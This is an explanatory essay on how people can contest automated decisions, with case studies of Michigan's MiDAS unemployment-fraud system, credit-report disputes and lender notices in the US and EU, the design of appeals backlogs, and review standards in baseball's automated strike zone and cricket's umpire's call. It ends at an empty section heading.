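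The three factors give a different answer for a refused loan. They bind governments and not private lenders, but they are still useful here. A refused applicant may lose the house she hoped to buy, and the lender may have made a mistake. But suspending the refusal would mean lending her the money before anyone had checked the decision, and a lender that paid out 200,000 could lose far more than ten weeks of benefit. The lender could protect her more cheaply by reviewing the refusal quickly and holding its interest rate open until the review finished.

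Suspending a decision during an appeal does not help people applying for a benefit for the first time, because they have no payments to continue. It could have protected households whose ration cards Telangana cancelled, but a household refused on its first application would have needed a quick decision or temporary help.

### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had obtained benefits by fraud. The agency was short of money. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and that the state's auditor thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District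 Court for the Eastern District of Michigan adds that a contractor recommended automation to overcome the staff's reluctance to find people guilty of fraud.

According to the court's opinion, MiDAS compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks when she had truthfully reported no work.

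When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the person a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with a list of possible answers. If she chose "I needed the money", the system found intentional fraud, even if she had denied giving false information on purpose. It also found fraud if she missed the deadline for replying, which was 10 days for people who had opted for electronic correspondence and 14 days for people who used the post.

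Many of them did not know that they had a deadline. MiDAS examined claims up to six years old, so it sent notices to people who no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. It also sent emails asking them to check their accounts, but these did not mention fraud or eligibility. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, the system kept sending letters to the same addresses. Michelle Davison told the agency that she was living in a homeless shelter, but it never sent her another copy of the questionnaire it had posted to her previous address.

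After a finding of fraud, the person had 30 days to appeal. One notice explained why the agency thought it had overpaid her. Another, with the same title but often a different case number, accused her of deliberately misleading the agency without giving reasons. Neither told her that she could appeal late if she had a good reason. Many people learned of the finding only after the 30 days had passed.

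For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the overpayment, and the debt accrued 1% interest a month. Khadija Cole's notice listed wages of exactly $733.45 for each of 13 weeks, which she attributed to the averaging. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. When people did not pay, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted, and if that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

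Some missed messages were not the agency's fault. Patti Jo Cahoo, who faced a penalty of $28,380, admitted regularly deleting its emails, and someone had checked her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. Cole and another plaintiff later admitted fraud in agreements over their debts. But failing to answer a message is poor evidence of intent to deceive. The agency also gave Cahoo ten days to reply, then took more than a year to decide that her silence meant fraud.

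Lyons and colleagues recommend warning a person before making an adverse decision, letting her respond, and then telling her how to seek a review. MiDAS had a version of each step, so an agency also needs to check that the steps work. For example, it could state the accusation and the possible penalty in the first message and start the time limit only when it has evidence that the person received that message, and it should stop the time limit if a letter is returned.

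### How many findings were wrong

The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015, after claimants had sued, and then began to review those it had already made. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that an early review covered 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%.

Carr gives 93% as the error rate of the whole system, but Associated Press (2017) reports that it applied to cases handled solely by computer. The complete review produced lower figures, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

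| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Involving an investigator did not guarantee a sound decision. Staff could take over most stages of a case, but when they decided whether someone had committed fraud, they could use the same programmed rules as the computer.

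A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. In most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to answer the questionnaire, whatever the person had done. The reversals therefore show how often the agency lacked good grounds for alleging fraud, not how often it had paid the right amount. The allegation still mattered, because the penalty could make a debt five times as large.

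Nobody had appealed in these 62,784 cases. Another 4,955 cases had gone through the appeals process. The review reversed about 44,100 unappealed findings, so even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, but Carr describes people who had already lost their homes, had their cars repossessed or gone bankrupt, and some who were still failing credit checks years later. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without a fair process. A $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began.

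A deadline also limited who could receive this money. People had to bring a claim within six months of first losing property, so the settlement covered only those whose first loss came on or after March 9, 2015, six months before the lawsuit. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the agency initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected. Only 8,205 were eligible for the settlement, and 3,206 of them filed claims. Payments for hardships such as bankruptcy and eviction went to 969 people and averaged $4,131.

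### Collecting a debt that someone disputes

Grant Bauserman, who brought the case, had met his deadline. In December 2014, the agency told him that he owed $19,910, and he appealed through its website. The agency forwarded the appeal for a hearing, but the hearings office sent it back. In June 2015, with the appeal still undecided, the agency took his tax refund. It finally looked at the information he had submitted, accepted that he had been eligible all along and cancelled its findings in September, almost ten months after making them. It then returned his money.

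Teddy Broe, the other remaining plaintiff, missed the deadline because the agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer used. He appealed in April 2015, and the agency took his tax refunds in May. It first rejected his appeal as too late, then reconsidered and decided in his favour in November. Suspending the agency's decision during an appeal would have protected Bauserman, but Broe also needed a deadline that took account of when he found out about the decision.

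A federal appeals court considered this distinction in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. None of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost benefits they were receiving. The agency had refused them new benefits or taken refunds or wages months or years after it issued its notices. They formally had 30 days to object before the findings became final. The court held that Goldberg did not clearly cover such a case, so the two supervisors they had sued were immune. It did not decide whether the notices were lawful.

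Months of delay before collection don't help someone who first learns of a debt when her tax refund is taken. An agency could treat the first attempt to collect as a new notice, and start the appeal period from that date for people who had not received the earlier one.

Michigan has since accepted a stricter rule on collection. A second case affected more than 23,000 workers. Claimants said the state's unemployment agency had demanded repayment of pandemic benefits before establishing whether they had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) describes the $55 million settlement. The agency agreed not to collect an overpayment until the person has used up all their appeal rights and had a chance to ask for a waiver, for example because of financial hardship.

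The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, explains that the rules already generally prohibited collecting during an appeal. But the agency's software could not distinguish debts under appeal from those the agency had finished deciding. When collections resumed in September 2025, letters went to more than 350,000 people, some of whom, the group says, had won their appeals years earlier. A rule that pauses collection can therefore fail if the system that sends the demands lacks an accurate record of appeals.

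### When appeals arrive faster than decisions

Slow reviews worsened the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The authority stopped their payments and demanded repayment of earlier ones, which came to tens of thousands of euros for some families. Parents could object, but many waited for an answer far longer than the law allowed while their debts grew. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

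A long queue can build up even when reviewers decide only slightly fewer appeals than they receive. If 1,100 appeals arrive each week and reviewers decide 1,000, the backlog grows by 100 a week and reaches 5,200 after a year. If reviewers take appeals in order, a new one then waits 5,200 / 1,000 = 5.2 weeks. After two years the wait is 10.4 weeks, although reviewers still decide 91% as many appeals as they receive.

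Hiring enough reviewers to decide 1,100 appeals a week would stop the backlog from growing but not clear it. A new appeal would still wait about 4.7 weeks. To clear the 5,200 cases within another year, the office would have to decide 1,200 a week, a fifth more than it did at first. It could get the same result with fewer new reviewers by making fewer mistakes in its first decisions, so that fewer people needed to appeal.

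A backlog can also stop growing because the wait deters people from appealing. If 100 people a week decide not to appeal, new appeals fall to 1,000 a week and the queue levels off. The office's figures would then look stable, even though some of those people had good cases.

An automated system makes a sudden backlog more likely, because it can issue decisions much faster than people can review them. If everyone in the 62,784 uncontested MiDAS cases had appealed, an office deciding 1,000 cases a week would have needed more than a year to hear them, even with no other appeals.

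While the office is short of reviewers, it can still choose which appeals to decide first. Suppose a tenth of the appeals come from people who have lost the income they live on. If reviewers always take these 110 cases first, they can decide them within about a week and still have time for 890 others. The most urgent appeals would be decided more than four weeks sooner, while a new appeal joining the 5,200 less urgent ones in the queue would wait 5.8 weeks instead of 5.2. The office would need a reliable way to identify urgent cases, because every appellant would have a reason to describe their own as urgent.

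Whether an appeal suspends the decision also determines who pays for a backlog. If payments stop during an appeal, the claimant bears the cost of a delay she cannot control, and the agency keeps the money for longer. If payments continue, the agency bears more of the cost and has a reason to hire reviewers. An agency unwilling to continue payments from the start could agree to resume them if it has not decided an appeal within, say, eight weeks.

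## Giving people the information to contest a credit decision

A person who hears about a decision in time to appeal still needs to know what to object to. Michigan's fraud notices often gave no reasons, but a single agency held the records and made the decision. When a loan is refused, several companies may have contributed, and the mistake may lie with one that the applicant has never dealt with.

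### From a credit file to a refusal

Suppose a hypothetical applicant, Elena, asks a bank for a loan. The bank buys her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments, and adds details from her application, such as her income. A scoring model then estimates how likely she is to repay, and the bank refuses anyone whose score is below a cut-off. Something can go wrong at each step:

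| Step | Possible error | What Elena can see |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Her file lists someone else's debt, or the bank has recorded an old salary | Her credit file, if she asks for it, but not always the bank's own records |
| Model | The model misjudges people in her situation | At most her score and the main reasons for it |
| Lender's rule | The cut-off is too strict, or the bank counts something it should ignore | Very little, since banks seldom publish their rules |
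| Application of the rule | Faulty software calculates her score wrongly | Nothing that distinguishes her refusal from a correct one |

Elena can most easily find errors in the data, because she knows her own salary and debts. A fault in the model is much harder to recognise. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a hospital's model that predicts Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to show that he belongs to the other 5%. To do that, he needs to know that the model relied on his diet and why that was a mistake. A seasonal worker with large savings would face the same difficulty if a credit model treated irregular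 income as a sign of risk.

Applicants have almost no chance of finding an error in the software. In March 2022, the American credit bureau Equifax changed its code so that some calculations used a fixed date instead of the current one. According to *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), an order by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, the fault lasted about three weeks. It lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points, including 139,000 who lost 25 or more. Thousands may have received worse offers of credit as a result. Someone who checked her file during those weeks could have found every debt and payment listed correctly.

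### What American lenders must tell a refused applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons. If the lender relied on a credit file, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to tell the applicant that they can get a free copy from the bureau that supplied the file and dispute any errors. Maneesha Mithal, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described this second requirement to a Senate subcommittee in 2013.

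If Elena lived in the United States, her bank might say that her income was insufficient for the amount she had requested. That would tell her which part of her application to check, but not which income figure the bank had used. Her credit file probably wouldn't show that figure either, because American credit reports generally don't list income.

Neither law gives her a general right to have a person reconsider the refusal. A bureau must investigate an item she disputes. If it corrects the item, she can apply again, but the bank does not have to reopen her first application.

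The dispute process also covers only information that is inaccurate or incomplete. An applicant with a genuine medical debt cannot use it to argue that lenders should ignore such debts. In January 2025, the CFPB issued a rule that would have stopped lenders from considering them. A court cancelled the rule in July, after the CFPB's new leadership joined the trade associations challenging it, according to *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin. Sixteen states have passed their own bans on reporting medical debt, but the CFPB now says federal law may override them.

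Specific reasons are harder to give when a model combines many pieces of information. Under CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders using artificial intelligence could not rely on the CFPB's published checklist of sample reasons if the listed reasons did not accurately describe why they had refused someone. The CFPB has since withdrawn that circular, which is listed in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025). CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it also withdrew an earlier circular on refusals based on complex algorithms in May 2025. The statute still requires lenders to give specific reasons, but they no longer have the regulator's explanation of how that duty applies to such models.

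The CFPB has also narrowed the grounds for objecting to a model. Its credit discrimination rules used to support claims of disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, such as people of one race. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the CFPB removed those provisions effective July 21, 2026. A refused applicant could rarely have made such a claim from her own notice alone, because it depends on how the lender treated other applicants.

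### How many files contain errors

Much of what is known about errors in American credit files comes from a study the FTC reported to Congress in December 2012. Trained helpers reviewed 2,968 credit reports with 1,001 randomly selected people, usually one report from each of the three large bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. They encouraged anyone who found a possible error that could affect their credit standing to dispute it in the normal way. The researchers then obtained new reports and treated any change as confirmation of an error. They also had credit scores recalculated to see whether the corrections changed them.

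| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one item | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a change in credit score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a lower-risk category | About 50 | 5% |

The last group had probably been paying too much for credit, or would have if they had borrowed. Most changes in score were small. The FTC reported that about one in 20 participants had a score change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100 points.

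Of the 262 people who disputed something, 79% got a change. That figure may overstate how often they were right, because a bureau must delete a disputed item it cannot verify, even if the item is true. The 79% also includes people whose files may still have contained errors. Only 56 of the 262 obtained no change at all, but the FTC later surveyed 121 participants with at least one unresolved dispute, so at least 65 of them must have succeeded on one item and failed on another. Of the 121, 84 still believed some of the information was wrong, and 42 of those planned to give up.

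The participants also had help that most people lack, because someone trained to read credit reports sat down with them and looked for mistakes. The 26% is the share who found something to dispute with that help. It is weak evidence of how many would do so alone, and no evidence about people who never look at their files until a lender refuses them.

### What happens to a dispute now

Equifax was handling about 765,000 disputes a month when the CFPB issued its order in January 2025. The order describes how Equifax dealt with them, though the company settled without admitting the findings.

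A person who disputed an item online had to choose a description from a short menu that covered less than a quarter of Equifax's internal categories. Equifax usually sent the complaint as a numeric code, with any documents, to the bank or debt collector that had supplied the information. The supplier replied with a two-digit code that meant the item was accurate or that Equifax should change or delete it. In the vast majority of cases, Equifax followed this reply without reviewing it, even if the person's documents contradicted it. *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), a briefing by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, compares credit bureaus to "a judge who always rules for the defendant."

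Equifax also in effect limited repeat disputes. If someone disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, Equifax presumed that the later disputes were frivolous unless they included new information. But it did not publish its criteria for acceptable documents or tell people when or why it had rejected one. It could refuse a reliable letter for showing only part of an account number. A person could use up her disputes without anyone having read her evidence, whereas a baseball player loses a challenge only when the machine confirms the umpire's call.

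Information deleted after a successful dispute could reappear. If a lender sold a debt to a new collector, the collector could report it again, and Equifax's software might not match it to the item it had already deleted. The FTC's follow-up study had found only two people whose deleted information reappeared, about 1% of those whose reports had changed. The order doesn't give a comparable rate for Equifax.

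Equifax paid a $15 million penalty and agreed to change how it handles disputes. Its website must show people the disputed record, offer every category of dispute and give examples of acceptable evidence. Equifax must also check answers from suppliers for contradictions and look at a person's earlier disputes before rejecting a repeated one.

People who know exactly what is wrong with their credit file may still be unable to get it corrected. ProPublica (2026) describes Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado whose credit score fell by about 85 points because her file listed her former husband's $240,000 student loan. The company managing the loan confirmed that she did not owe it. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, but all three bureaus answered that they had verified the debt as hers. When she sent another dispute by certified mail, TransUnion replied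 by postcard that it did not believe the request had come from her. She sued the bureaus in January 2026. Like Bismillah Bee, who traced the car that officials had attributed to her husband, Sheppard found the error and evidence of it, but the reviewers did not act on them.

The credit bureaus have had few people to review the evidence submitted in disputes. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items. If every item had needed human review, each worker would have had to handle almost 900 per working day. TransUnion says it has since hired more staff.

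### Why recent figures are hard to read

The credit bureaus do not publish how many direct disputes succeed. The public figures cover complaints to the CFPB, which people are supposed to make only after disputing an item with the credit bureau. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025. Companies reported correcting something or giving other non-monetary relief in 40% of the cases they received, and giving only an explanation in 51%.

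These complaints are a poor measure of the number of errors. They rose from about 70,000 a month in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, and errors in credit files are unlikely to have increased sixfold in that time. The CFPB attributes part of the increase to social media influencers and AI tools, and says that some firms charge people to challenge accurate information. One person can also complain about several companies at once.

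It isn't clear how many complainants had already used the dispute process. About 90% said they had, according to CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax's records confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion's in about 30%, while Experian's usually showed a higher rate than complainants reported. Complainants' answers were much the same for all three companies, so the bureaus probably kept or searched their records differently.

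ProPublica found that Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025, but Equifax's did not fall similarly. ProPublica links the declines to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB, and notes that Equifax was bound by its new settlement. That fits the pattern, but there are other possible explanations. TransUnion says it began sending some complaints from third parties to a different internal channel, and the CFPB says companies had been using different definitions of relief. The CFPB is still suing Experian, alleging that it failed to tell data suppliers about disputes in more than two million cases. Experian denies wrongdoing.

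In February 2026, the CFPB added notices telling people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB. They may have to wait up to 45 days before taking the matter further, according to *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes* (2026). The change could reduce baseless complaints, but it also moves more cases into a process whose results the public cannot see.

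### The European right to contest

European law comes closer to giving a refused applicant an appeal against the decision itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A lender may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the applicant consents, but it must let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Lyons and colleagues note that GDPR guidance points to an internal review, so the lender that refused her would also hear her objection.

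Article 22 covers decisions based on automated processing alone. This left a gap, because the company that calculates a credit score is often not the one that refuses the loan. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. Lenders could say that an employee had decided, even if that person nearly always followed the score. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so Article 22 can apply to the agency. An applicant may still have trouble proving how heavily her bank relied on the score, because she sees only the refusal.

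The same court ruled on explanations in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her personal data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

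These rights are useful for someone in Elena's position. European law also lets her ask for a copy of the personal data the bank holds on her and have mistakes corrected, so she could discover that it had recorded the wrong salary. But she has to ask, whereas an American lender must send a notice unprompted. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also gives applicants a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. How useful any of these rights is depends on whether the person who intervenes can and does change the result.

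### Advice for next time and evidence of a mistake

In the Austrian case, the court suggested that a company might explain an assessment by saying how the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It is easy to produce because a program can change the applicant's details until the model's result changes, and nobody has to understand how the model works.

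Counterfactual explanations are the usual way to provide recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better result next time. Suppose Elena earns €34,000 a year, but the bank has recorded her old salary of €29,000. With her debts, she needs €32,000 to qualify. The bank tells her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned €3,000 more, which is correct according to its records.

Elena reasonably adds €3,000 to her real salary and concludes that she needs €37,000. She works longer hours for a year, reaches that figure, applies again with a new payslip and gets the loan. She had qualified all along, but because the advice appears to have worked, neither she nor the bank has any reason to suspect that the first refusal was a mistake.

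If the bank had changed its wording slightly and told Elena that she needed an income of at least €32,000, she would have seen at once that something was wrong. But it might instead have told her that she would have qualified with €4,000 less debt, which could be equally true and would not have drawn her attention to her income. Huang and Grote make this point with a mortgage applicant whose bank has miscalculated her debts as a share of her income. Errors of this kind are unpredictable, so the bank cannot know which counterfactual would expose one. Huang and Grote conclude that it would be easier to show applicants the data on file and ask them to confirm it. Seeing her income listed as €29,000 would have been enough for Elena to notice the error.

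The two purposes also call for different information. Someone who wants advice needs to hear about things she can change, such as her savings, while someone who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the result would have been different if she had been of another race or sex. Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to rely on a finding that it would have been, even if a smaller change to something else, such as an extra year's work experience, would also have reversed the decision.

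Using counterfactuals to check for discrimination can require testing many combinations of changes. In one example, an employer's model would still have rejected an applicant if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but not if she had been a white man. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. Two characteristics give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

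The lender also has a reason not to volunteer the most revealing explanation for a refusal, because evidence of an error could expose it to complaints or a lawsuit. Advice on how to qualify suits both the lender and the applicant. If several explanations are true, the lender can choose the one that makes the refusal look most reasonable.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants put their own questions to the model. Elena could ask what would have happened if her income had been €34,000, and the answer would reveal a discrepancy. The number of questions would be limited, because someone who could ask enough of them might reconstruct the model or infer other people's private information. This limit would be stricter than the one on challenges in baseball, where a team keeps its challenge if it succeeds, because applicants would use up a question even if it found an error. They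 could start with the explanation they think most likely or spread their questions across different subjects. Many wouldn't know which facts about themselves mattered, so Huang and Grote also suggest having trained caseworkers help them, which would cost much more than an automatic message.

An applicant shouldn't have to prove her whole case at this stage. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to reverse the decision, and they require only the first. A recent payslip that contradicts the bank's record should be enough for someone to look again, even if the bank might still refuse the loan for another reason.

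### Why lenders rarely discover wrongful refusals

A bank can misjudge a whole group of people without noticing, because the applicants it refuses never get the chance to repay. Suppose it earns 1,000 on each repaid loan and loses 6,000 on each default. It should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 6,000 / (1,000 + 6,000), or about 86%. A baseball player can use the same calculation to decide when to challenge a call. Suppose also that, out of 1,000 applicants, the bank accepts 700, of whom 665 repay and 35 default.

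The bank refuses the other 300. Of these, 200 have an 80% chance of repaying, so 160 of them would have repaid. The bank was still right to refuse them, because it would have lost an average of 400 on each loan. The other 100 have a 95% chance of repaying, as good as the people it accepted, but a fault in the model gave them low scores. The bank would have earned an average of 650 on each of them, or 65,000 in all.

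A wrongful refusal is therefore not the same as the refusal of someone who would have repaid. Five of the 100 wrongly refused people would have defaulted, and most of the 200 rightly refused people would have repaid. Even if the bank could see what each person would have done, it would need results for many similar people to tell whether a decision had been reasonable.

But the bank gets no repayment data from the people it refuses. Its records show 700 loans with a 95% repayment rate, and they would look the same if the 100 applicants it wrongly refused had been terrible risks. If the bank uses those records to update its model, it learns more about the kind of people it already accepts. A fault that excludes everyone with a particular characteristic could last indefinitely, because the bank has no borrowers with that characteristic whose repayments would reveal the mistake.

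Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and their repayments may later appear in their credit files. That evidence is incomplete because the other lender may have charged a different rate or lent less, and the people it accepted may have been better risks than those every lender refused.

The bank has a financial reason to find the 100 people it misjudged, so indifference is not the whole difficulty. Applicants can help most easily with errors in the data. If Elena tells the bank that its figure for her salary is wrong, the bank can check it, whereas nobody can know whether she would have repaid a loan she never received.

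## Choosing the reviewer and the standard of review

Rebecca Sheppard's loan company had confirmed that she did not owe the $240,000 on her credit file, but the bureaus that reviewed her dispute left the debt there. An appeal corrects errors only if the reviewer judges the contested cases more accurately than the first decision-maker, or has evidence the first decision-maker lacked. The designer of the process must also choose a standard of review, which is how wrong a decision must appear before the reviewer changes it.

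### When a second look adds errors

Suppose 1,000 people appeal, and 50 of them have received a wrong decision. The reviewer is right 90% of the time, whether the original decision was right or wrong. She corrects 45 of the 50 errors but also reverses 95 of the 950 correct decisions, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 100.

The reviewer overturns 14% of the decisions, which would not alarm anyone, but 95 of her 140 reversals are mistakes. She leaves 10% of the cases wrong regardless of how many were wrong originally, so she reduces errors only if more than 10% of the appealed decisions were wrong.

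A stricter standard of review can prevent this. Suppose she reverses a decision only when the evidence against it is very strong. She now corrects just 30 of the 50 errors but reverses only five correct decisions. The table compares the two standards and adds a case in which 400 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong.

| Wrong decisions before review | Wrong after ordinary review | Wrong after strict review |
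|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 25 |
| 400 | 100 | 163 |

The strict standard works better when most appeals are weak and worse when many are strong. Many disability benefit appeals in England and Wales are probably strong. Tribunals there overturn 65% of the decisions they review at hearings. If tribunals were right 90% of the time, about 69% of those decisions were wrong, at least on the evidence available by the hearing. The table also counts every error equally, although wrongly refusing a benefit may do much more harm than wrongly granting one.

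A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to her accuracy on appeals. Baseball umpires get about 93% of calls right, but they get only 60% right on pitches within half an inch of the edge of the strike zone. A reviewer who relies on the same faulty record as the first decision-maker may do worse still. For example, an official who looked up Bismillah Bee's husband in the same merged database would have found the same faulty car record.

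### The rule a machine applies

A reviewer's method also determines what counts as an error. Baseball's rulebook measures the strike zone as the batter stands ready to swing, from just below his kneecap to midway between his shoulders and the top of his trousers. ABS instead uses a flat rectangle that runs from 27% to 53.5% of his standing height, or 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground for a batter six feet tall. Crouching therefore shrinks the rulebook zone but not the rectangle.

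Wang and colleagues trace these differences to practical choices. In 2023 the league tested a zone based on the batter's stance, but the tracking system had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder, so the league went back to percentages of the batter's height. It had already tried setting the top of the zone at 56% and 51%, and in 2024 it settled on 53.5%. It had hoped that a smaller zone would reduce strikeouts and give fans more action, but walks increased as strikeouts fell. The final setting reduced strikeouts slightly in testing.

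The rectangle also differs from the zone that umpires had been calling, which an analysis by the players' union, the MLBPA, describes as an oval. For many hitters, the ABS zone has a lower top and a higher bottom, especially over the middle of the plate, but it also includes corners that the oval lacks. The pitch that ended Baltimore's game against Texas caught one of those corners, and even the pitcher had not thought it was a strike. Some calls may therefore have been reversed because the league changed the working rule, not because the umpire misjudged the pitch.

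Wang and colleagues conclude that it is better to treat such technology as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. They compare it to speed cameras, many of which catch only drivers who exceed the posted limit by several miles an hour. Similarly, when Michigan's MiDAS benefits system spread a worker's quarterly wages equally over 13 weeks, it in effect applied a rule that people earn the same amount every week. A reviewer who accepted those weekly figures would have repeated the error, however carefully she read the file.

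Machines make measurement errors too. Abramitzky and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which the tennis version of Hawk-Eye had a mean error of 3.6 mm. The distances they report for challenges between 2006 and 2008 imply that roughly one challenged ball in 12 landed within 3.6 mm of the edge of the line, close enough for an average error to change the result. For baseball, Wang and colleagues report a median error of 0.17 inches (4.3 mm), a figure league officials gave in 2025. ABC7's *Best, worst automated balls-and-strikes challenges* (2026) reports that a dozen challenges in the first four days of the 2026 season concerned pitches within the system's stated margin of error.

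Umpire Scorecards notes that ABS apparently makes no allowance for this margin. If it places a pitch just outside the zone, the pitch is a ball. This is reasonable if umpires are right only 60% of the time on such pitches, because the cameras are then more reliable even when their measurements are uncertain. The comparison slightly favours the cameras, since the 60% figure comes from tracking data.

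Confidence in a reviewer can also come from how it presents its decisions. One fan told Wang and colleagues that ABS was "99% accurate", although the league publishes no official performance figures. Fans attributed their trust to the ten-second animation that stadiums show after each challenge.

### Cricket's "umpire's call"

Cricket makes it harder for a reviewer to change a decision. The International Cricket Council's rules for the 2026 men's T20 World Cup require the off-field umpire to leave a decision alone unless he has "a high degree of confidence" that it should change. He may not express his answer to the on-field umpire as a probability.

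In leg-before-wicket (lbw) decisions, ball-tracking predicts whether a ball that struck the batter's leg would otherwise have hit the stumps. If the ball would only have clipped the stumps, with its centre passing outside them, the result is "umpire's call" and the original decision stands. The table assumes that the ball met all other conditions for lbw.

| Predicted path | Umpire first said "out" | Umpire first said "not out" |
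|---|---|---|
| Centre of the ball hits the stumps | Out | Out |
| Ball clips the stumps, centre outside | Out | Not out |
| Ball misses | Not out | Not out |

The same principle applies when only part of the ball was in line with the stumps as it hit the leg. A side keeps its review if the decision stood only because of umpire's call.

The best defence of the rule is that part of the ball's path is only predicted. Anil Kumble, who headed the ICC's cricket committee, said that reviews were meant to correct clear errors while keeping the umpire as the decision-maker, "bearing in mind the element of prediction involved", according to ESPNcricinfo's *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS*. Gollapudi (2021), in *ICC's Cricket Committee set to back concept of 'umpire's call'*, reports that the committee had looked at recent cases in which the tracking technology or its operators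 had made mistakes.

Other parts of the rules fit this reasoning. There is no umpire's call on where the ball bounced, which the cameras can observe. *Umpire's Call explained* describes an lbw decision against Australia's Alex Carey that a reviewer reversed because just over half the ball had bounced outside the permitted area. Predictions also become less reliable the further the ball has to travel, so if it struck the batter three metres or more from the stumps, a "not out" decision stands even if the tracking shows a direct hit.

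The main objection to umpire's call is that two identical balls can produce opposite results. Virat Kohli, then India's captain, said it was "creating a lot of confusion" and that nobody should have to debate how much of the ball was hitting the stumps. In the four Tests India had just played against England, reviewers upheld 53 of the 65 contested decisions, 16 of them on umpire's call. Abolishing the category would not have reversed all 16, because a batter whom the umpire had given out to a ball clipping the stumps would still have been out.

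Umpire's call affects a large share of reviews. *Which team uses the DRS best?* (Jayaraman, 2020) examined the 1,141 Test reviews that followed the 2017 change to cricket's review quota. Its figures imply that about 21% of batters' reviews and 15% of fielding sides' reviews ended in umpire's call.

Umpires are imperfect too, so the committee's point that tracking is imperfect does not settle the argument. If tracking judged 80 of every 100 clipping balls correctly and umpires judged 65 correctly, keeping the umpires' decisions would add 15 errors. The half-ball margin is also the same whether the ball struck the batter one metre or two metres from the stumps, although the prediction is more certain at one metre. The rule is easier to defend as a choice to reverse only clear mistakes than as a way to get the most decisions right.

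Letting doubtful decisions stand is fairer in cricket than it would be in a benefits office, because umpire's call sometimes protects the batter and sometimes the fielding side. If a benefits reviewer let every doubtful refusal stand, the doubt would always count against the claimant.

### The wrong microphone in Adelaide

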